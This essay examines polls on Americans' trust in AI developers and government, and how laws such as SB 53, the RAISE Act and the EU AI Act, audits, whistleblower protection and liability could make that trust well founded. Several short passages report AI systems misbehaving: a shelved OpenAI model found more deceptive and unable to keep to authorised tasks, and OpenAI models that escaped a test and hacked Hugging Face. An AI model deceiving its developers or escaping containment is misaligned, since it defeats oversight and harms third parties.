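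The most likely explanation is that the teams asked about different things. AI companies would lose time and money in a slowdown, whereas agreeing that AI requires regulation commits a person to very little. Someone who trusts the companies can easily agree, especially when the companies ask for rules, as Anthropic did when it proposed mandatory safety tests.

The conjoint experiment supports this explanation. People with high confidence in technology companies slightly preferred government rules to company rules, and people with little confidence preferred them more strongly. Distrust of companies seems to have less effect on whether people want rules than on who they want to write them and how much they want them to restrict companies.

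The questions about trust also differed. Bullock and colleagues asked about the creators of AI, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked about technology companies in general, and a person may trust a phone maker but not a chatbot developer. Some people also tend to choose high numbers whatever the question, which in the seven-country survey would make people who trust companies look keener on regulation than they are. Bullock's team partly guarded against this by including a statement that opposed slowing AI down and reversing its scores.

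Differences between countries may also contribute. Lundgren and Tallberg estimated a single effect of trust for all seven countries, so a positive link in India or Brazil could have cancelled out a negative one in the United States.

The result could have shifted in either direction in the two and a half years between the surveys. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) note in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that even leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Americans who trust those leaders might now support a slowdown for that reason.

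Party politics probably has the opposite effect. In 2023, political orientation was almost unrelated to support for slowing AI down, and conservatives were slightly more supportive of bans than liberals. By 2026, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to think AI was developing too fast, and they had also become more distrustful of the companies. A pollster could settle much of this by asking the same American sample both whether AI requires regulation and whether the government should slow it down.

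### What "none of the above" means

Even people who agree that somebody should oversee AI may not trust anyone in particular to do it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND survey of 2,000 American adults from March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher, and 48% rated it 10. The question described the overseer as a "responsible entity", which made oversight easy to support.

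The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who picked another option, more than half chose one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion or preferring not to answer, but it could equally mean that people distrust everyone on the list.

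Their reading has some support. There was no "don't know" option, so undecided people had no better answer than "none of the above". When ITIF's poll let people say they weren't sure whom to trust on AI, 25% did. Americans in households earning over $50,000 were also more likely than the poorest group to choose either partnership over "none of the above", but they weren't clearly more likely to choose private firms or the US government. Some poorer respondents may not have known what a public-private partnership is.

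People's views on monitoring provide another test. Sargent and colleagues used a statistical model that compares each choice with "none of the above". For a multinational partnership, the coefficient on the importance of monitoring is 0.208. This is the change in the natural logarithm of the odds for each extra point on the ten-point scale. The odds here are the number of people choosing a multinational partnership divided by the number choosing "none of the above". Five extra points multiply them by:

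e^(5 × 0.208) = e^1.04 ≈ 2.8

Suppose that among people who rate monitoring at 5, ten choose a multinational partnership for every twenty who choose "none of the above". Among otherwise similar people who rate it at 10, about 28 would choose the partnership for every twenty who choose "none of the above". The same calculation for the other choices gives:

| Choice, compared with "none of the above" | Coefficient per point | Five extra points multiply the odds by |
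|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 0.208 | 2.8 |
| US government | 0.111 | 1.7 |
| Public-private partnership | 0.023 (could be chance) | 1.1 |
| Private firms | −0.097 | 0.6 |
| No oversight necessary | −0.314 | 0.2 |
| Foreign government | −0.369 | 0.2 |

People who chose "none of the above" were keener on monitoring AI than similar people who chose private firms, and about as keen as those who chose a public-private partnership. People with no opinion would probably have been lukewarm about monitoring, so this suggests that many who chose "none of the above" had thought about the question and disliked the options. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a person can feel strongly that somebody should monitor AI without knowing who should do it.

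The Future of Life Institute's survey gives better evidence of real distrust. Bryson Gillette found that one in five Americans trusted no one for guidance on AI safety. The share was 26% among those who scored highest on a test of what AI can already do, so the answer probably isn't just a way of saying "I don't know", which should be most common among people who know little about AI. The lowest scorers trusted AI companies more, and named them as their first choice to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI.

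Some people may also have chosen "none of the above" because they don't want anyone to operate such systems. In the same survey, 30% thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. The RAND question had no option for this view, and every other answer assumed that the systems would exist. "None of the above" therefore probably combines distrust, indecision and opposition to the technology, and RAND's published figures don't separate the three.

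RAND could learn more about why people chose "none of the above" by checking how long they took to answer. In its 2018 survey, GovAI found that failing to respond to a question was linked to inattention, measured partly by unusually short or long completion times. If people who chose "none of the above" also had unusual completion times, that would strengthen the case that they had no opinion. A simpler option would be a new survey that offers "I don't know", "I don't trust any of these" and "nobody should operate them" as separate answers.

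The RAND survey also found that people who were more concerned about China leading the world in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms over "none of the above". When concern was five points higher, the odds were about 2.0 times as high for the government and 1.7 times as high for private firms. Fear of China seems to make people more willing to leave AI to the US government or American firms, whereas a desire for monitoring makes them less willing to leave it to companies.

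### People who trust neither companies nor government

Probably more than half of Americans lack confidence in both the companies and the government. In Pew's February survey, 33% had at least "some" confidence in the companies and 25% had that much in the government. Even if no one had confidence in both, 42% would have confidence in neither. If the two answers were unrelated, the figure would be about 50%. But people who trust the companies tend to trust the government too, so the true share is probably higher.

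Other polls find widespread doubt about the government. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lack faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that has changed little since 2023. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trust neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trust the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.

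The powers that would let a government restrain a company would also let it coerce one. If Congress required a licence to train the most powerful models, the regulator could refuse one to a company with poor security, which would make theft less likely. It could also threaten to withdraw a licence from a company that wouldn't help with mass surveillance, much as Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the supply chain label. Someone who shares both Tom's doubts and Maya's has to decide which danger is greater.

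The results from Bullock and colleagues suggest that distrust of AI companies and distrust of government can almost cancel out. A person 1 SD below average in trust in AI companies but 1 SD above average in trust in government would be about 0.50 SD above average in support for slowing AI down (0.27 + 0.23). If that person distrusted the government as much as the companies, the figure would be 0.04 (0.27 − 0.23). This assumes average trust in AI itself, but people who distrust both institutions usually distrust AI too, which would make them more supportive of slowing it down.

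People who trust no one seem to lean towards restraint. Bryson Gillette divided respondents by whether they accepted the development of expert-level AI under current conditions. The most sceptical group, 56% of adults, thought developers should never build it, or should build it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe. This group was the most likely to trust no one for guidance on AI safety.

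People can want more regulation without having much faith in the government. Someone who rates their trust in AI companies at two out of ten and in the government at three may still prefer that the government set the rules. Government decisions are also easier to challenge than a company's private ones because a court can overturn them, as Judge Lin did with Hegseth's wider bans. This helps explain why most Americans can want more regulation even though they expect the government to do it badly.

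Some distrust of the government is a reason to want regulation. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that the government was letting AI companies do whatever they wanted. She would probably tell a pollster she disapproves of the government's handling of AI, but she wants more regulation. A person who thinks officials don't understand AI might prefer a simple ban to a licensing system that depends on their judgement. Someone who fears surveillance may want laws that restrict the government's own use of AI.

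Other people may expect the companies to end up controlling whoever regulates them. When the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts, 75% expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over the state. The experts also named regulatory capture, in which companies gain power over the officials who oversee them, as one of their top concerns. To satisfy someone with this fear, a regulator would have to start out honest and competent and also stay independent of companies that are likely to be richer and better informed than it is.

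## What could make trust in developers well founded

No regulator or developer comes with a guarantee of honesty. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in a lecture published by the University of Cambridge, points out that this is why people need trust, since somebody with a complete guarantee wouldn't have to trust anyone. But more trust isn't necessarily better. O'Neill's *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* gives the example of savers who trusted too much and handed their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. She wants people to trust only those who deserve it.

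O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* sets two tests for any system that holds an institution to account. The system should give the institution a reason to behave well and give non-experts evidence they can use. Many systems fail the second test. Hospitals, for example, ask patients to sign consent forms that most can't follow, so a trustworthy doctor may end up less trusted than one who gave a short, honest explanation. O'Neill also notes that public trust generally fell in the same decades that accountability grew, though scandals may have caused both.

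She calls the study of public trust "largely a distraction" from the harder study of who deserves it. That is a fair warning about polls, because more public trust doesn't make a developer safer. But polls still matter because they influence which laws politicians pass.

### Claims that outsiders can check

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) suggest that developers should earn trust by making verifiable claims, meaning statements that could turn out to be false and for which people can weigh the evidence. A developer could say, for example, that fewer than 40 employees can copy the weights of its best model and that an outside firm checks the list every month, whereas "We take security seriously" is too vague to test. Brundage and colleagues point out that airline passengers rely on the laws, technology and institutions that keep flying safe, rather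 than on an aircraft maker's publicity about safety.

Brundage and colleagues list several ways developers can back up their claims. A developer can let outsiders audit it, hire people to attack its systems, pay anyone who finds a flaw, share records of incidents and keep logs that show who did what.

These tools work best on claims about the present. An auditor can confirm that few people have access to the weights today, but not that the developer would refuse a president's order next year. Brundage and colleagues accept that some important claims can't be verified. Those claims matter most to someone like Maya, who expects the founders to give in to pressure.

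### Promises that companies can withdraw

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause its work if necessary, whether or not its rivals paused too. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, cited that decision on 18 November when it released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

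The Center for AI Safety counted over 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They almost certainly had different reasons for signing, so the number of signatures is better evidence of Anthropic's reputation than of its conduct.

The withdrawn promise is evidence of how Anthropic behaves. The argument that a careful company that pauses alone only hands the lead to careless ones is a respectable reason for withdrawing it, but it was just as true when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic dropped that promise while competing with other companies, yet it refused to give up its two limits on military use when the Pentagon threatened its business. This record should reassure Maya more than Tom.

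In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relays a newspaper report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

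Delaying a major model costs money, so OpenAI's decision to hold one back after it failed tests is better evidence of sincerity than a published policy. However, OpenAI chose both the tests and the pass mark. Outsiders can test GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, but not the model OpenAI held back, so they can't judge how strict the pass mark was. The failed tests also concerned the model's own behaviour, so they don't show whether OpenAI could stop a spy from copying it.

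### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, turns some of these promises into legal duties for developers of the most advanced models. It took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it.

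The plan has to describe how the company protects unreleased weights against theft by outsiders or staff, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard. A company could plan to stop ordinary criminals, do nothing about foreign spies and still comply, as long as it was honest about this. It can also weaken the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. The fine for breaking the plan is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that has to publish a plan.

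SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban may be the law's most useful part because it gives companies a legal reason to make accurate claims, though it could also encourage vague ones.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Misuse counts only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack must also involve no meaningful human oversight. The 2025 espionage campaign that misused Claude probably wouldn't have qualified, however much damage it did, because people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

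In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law, SB 53, didn't apply, which its sponsor, Scott Wiener, considers a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the company changed its position in August.

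Even when a company reports an incident, the public won't learn which company it was. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the state will publish only an anonymous yearly summary. This secrecy keeps security details from attackers but fails O'Neill's second test, because nobody could use the summary to decide which developer to trust.

New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's SB 53, after an amendment that became law in March 2026. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls this the "Sacramento Effect". The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* sets out the remaining differences, including New York's 72-hour deadline for developers to report an incident and its requirement that large developers disclose their ownership structure and update it when ownership changes. The ownership requirement could help expose a hidden takeover, but it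 does not reduce an owner's power.

The European Union's AI Act requires more. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations does. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Under the code, theft of the weights is a serious incident in itself, which a developer should normally report within five days. Developers should also protect against at least insiders and non-state attackers.

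| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Publish and follow a plan for protecting unreleased weights | Publish cybersecurity practices | "Adequate" cybersecurity for the model and the machines that hold it |
| Misuse | Assess and reduce catastrophic risks | Assess and reduce catastrophic risks | Test models for weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks |
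| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power over releases | None | None | The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) rates the European code as fully covering intentional misuse and the two American laws as covering it only partly. It rates all three as fully covering information security. That seems generous to California, where developers would have to report few thefts.

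A published plan can reduce misuse by customers and theft of the weights, if the plan is good and the company follows it. It offers very little protection against government demands. SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. An "all lawful uses" clause in such a contract could therefore override parts of the law. The AI Act also exempts AI systems that serve only military or national security purposes.

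The main argument for published plans over fixed standards is that AI changes faster than legislators can write rules (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The state laws may not last, though, because, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate the most advanced models.

### Independent testing

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices while public bodies verify what the companies claim. The paper adds that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Without that capacity, the state mostly has to rely on the companies' own claims.

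Legislators have repeatedly tried to require outside audits. A draft of California's SB 53 required yearly audits from 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law requires none. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped in negotiations under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois succeeded in July 2026 with SB 315, which Dunne (2026) describes as the only legal duty of its kind in the United States. The audits start in 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Auditors will check whether each company follows its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass easily.

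*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly examine particular systems. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. Only the highest level would let them rule out serious deception by the company. As of December 2025, the best existing audits reached the first level, and nobody yet knew how to carry out the top two. Most outside testers had only an ordinary customer's access, and they assessed a single version of a model that the company might soon change.

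Outside testing can still be useful at this stage. The British and American government testing institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. With deeper access, auditors could check how well a company monitors its customers, who can reach its weights, and eventually whether an insider has given a model a secret loyalty. But an auditor can't protect a company from a government order. The proposal also concentrates on closed models, leaving out open-weight models that criminals can download.

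The auditors also need to be independent. The accounting scandal at the energy company Enron showed what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients for their income. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, though several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI companies and so have a stake in the idea. The pool of experts is small, and since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI.

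### Staff who report problems

Employees can reveal things that auditors miss, such as a theft that managers kept quiet. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

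The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers only people whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this protection. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed somebody copying the weights would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection.

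On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he learned that the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He says talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

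Both accounts could be partly true. Strict rules on sensitive information help keep secrets from spies, but a company could also use them to silence critics. An outsider can't tell which happened here without knowing exactly what the researchers shared.

SB 53 might not help in a case like this, because it protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but doesn't mention outside evaluators. Adding approved evaluators to the list of recipients would be a modest change that would let staff speak to experts without letting them give secrets to anyone they liked. The list has another weakness when the danger is the federal government itself. An employee who learned of a secret federal demand could still go to the state attorney general, but might have no protection if the demand was lawful.

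### Power to block a release

A regulator that can block a release can stop a developer from selling a model that gives customers dangerous help. It can also stop a developer from publishing dangerous weights, which matters more because nobody can recall weights once they are published. The European Commission can ask for a recall, which would work for a model that customers use through accounts but would come too late for one they had already downloaded.

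New York's legislature voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Anthropic has since proposed giving government the authority to block or recall dangerous releases.

A government power to block the release of a developer's strongest model would not prevent theft, since the weights would still be on the developer's computers. It would also give the government another way to pressure the developer. Courts could limit that danger if they could review each decision quickly, and giving the power to an agency that doesn't buy AI for the military would also help.

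### Liability, the public's first choice

The Anthropic Public Record asked Americans what should happen to ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest. Holding AI companies legally liable for harm came first, with 47% placing it among their top three choices. Putting safety ahead of growth came second with 44%, while 29% chose powerful independent watchdogs and 27% chose having developers slow down for safety's sake.

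Each person could choose only three measures, so the 71% who didn't choose watchdogs don't necessarily oppose them. Liability may have been popular partly because people are familiar with lawsuits. Putting safety ahead of growth is a goal that any of the other measures could serve, so it gives legislators little guidance.

Liability for harm gives a company a reason to watch its customers and guard its weights, even if no regulator tells it how. Liability should work best when someone misuses a model through an account, because the developer's records can show what the developer knew. If the weights were stolen, a victim would have to prove that the attacker had used the stolen model and that poor security had made the theft possible. Suing the developer makes even less sense if the attacker used a rival's copy or if the harm came from a government's lawful order. A catastrophe could also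 cost more than the company is worth, and some insurers already exclude harm from AI.

The state laws offer the public little of what it most wants. Only the attorney general can enforce them in California, New York and Illinois. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators dropped liability provisions from SB 53 after the industry lobbied against them. The RAISE Act lets a large developer argue that another person caused the harm, which is true in almost every case of misuse. Victims can still sue for negligence under ordinary law, but they would have to persuade a court to hold the developer liable for someone else's crime.

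### Whether checks would change public trust

The British government commissioned research on what would reassure people about AI. Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024) describes focus groups with 35 people, who each attended two 90-minute online sessions a week apart. Participants cared at least as much about who checks an AI product as about how it is checked. They wanted an independent body with technical expertise, and didn't believe that a profit-seeking company could judge its own products.

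Few participants wanted the details behind a certificate. They compared it to the mark on a box of British eggs, and for most of them a certificate was enough by itself. It wasn't enough for driverless cars, which many said they would use only after seeing other people use them safely. The term "safety testing" reassured participants more than "audit" did, and one man thought "trusted third party" sounded "a bit wishy-washy".

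If people accept an audit certificate without reading the audit, a worthless certificate may reassure them as much as a good one. O'Neill thinks audits that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are not worth having. Whoever approves the auditors therefore has to check the audits, because the public won't.

The focus groups are a weak guide to trust in AI developers. The researchers asked about health care, lesson plans, unlocking a phone and driverless cars, none of which raises the question of whether a company can keep out criminals or spies. When participants worried about bad actors spreading misinformation, the researchers classed that concern as outside the scope of AI assurance.

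Gilbert and Zandermann (2025), in *What the UK Thinks About AI*, cite larger British surveys that link comfort with AI to safeguards such as data security and human oversight. They argue that trust requires confidence in both the intentions behind AI and the competence of those who run it, which covers Tom's doubts and much of Maya's. But they write for the Tony Blair Institute, which wants faster adoption of AI. Also, what people say would reassure them may not predict how they would react to a real audit.

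The evidence that audits, laws or disclosures would change trust in developers is weak. Researchers who test this by telling some people that a developer has passed a security audit should also tell others that it has failed. If trust rose after a pass but didn't fall after a failure, the audit would be promoting developers without helping people judge their security.
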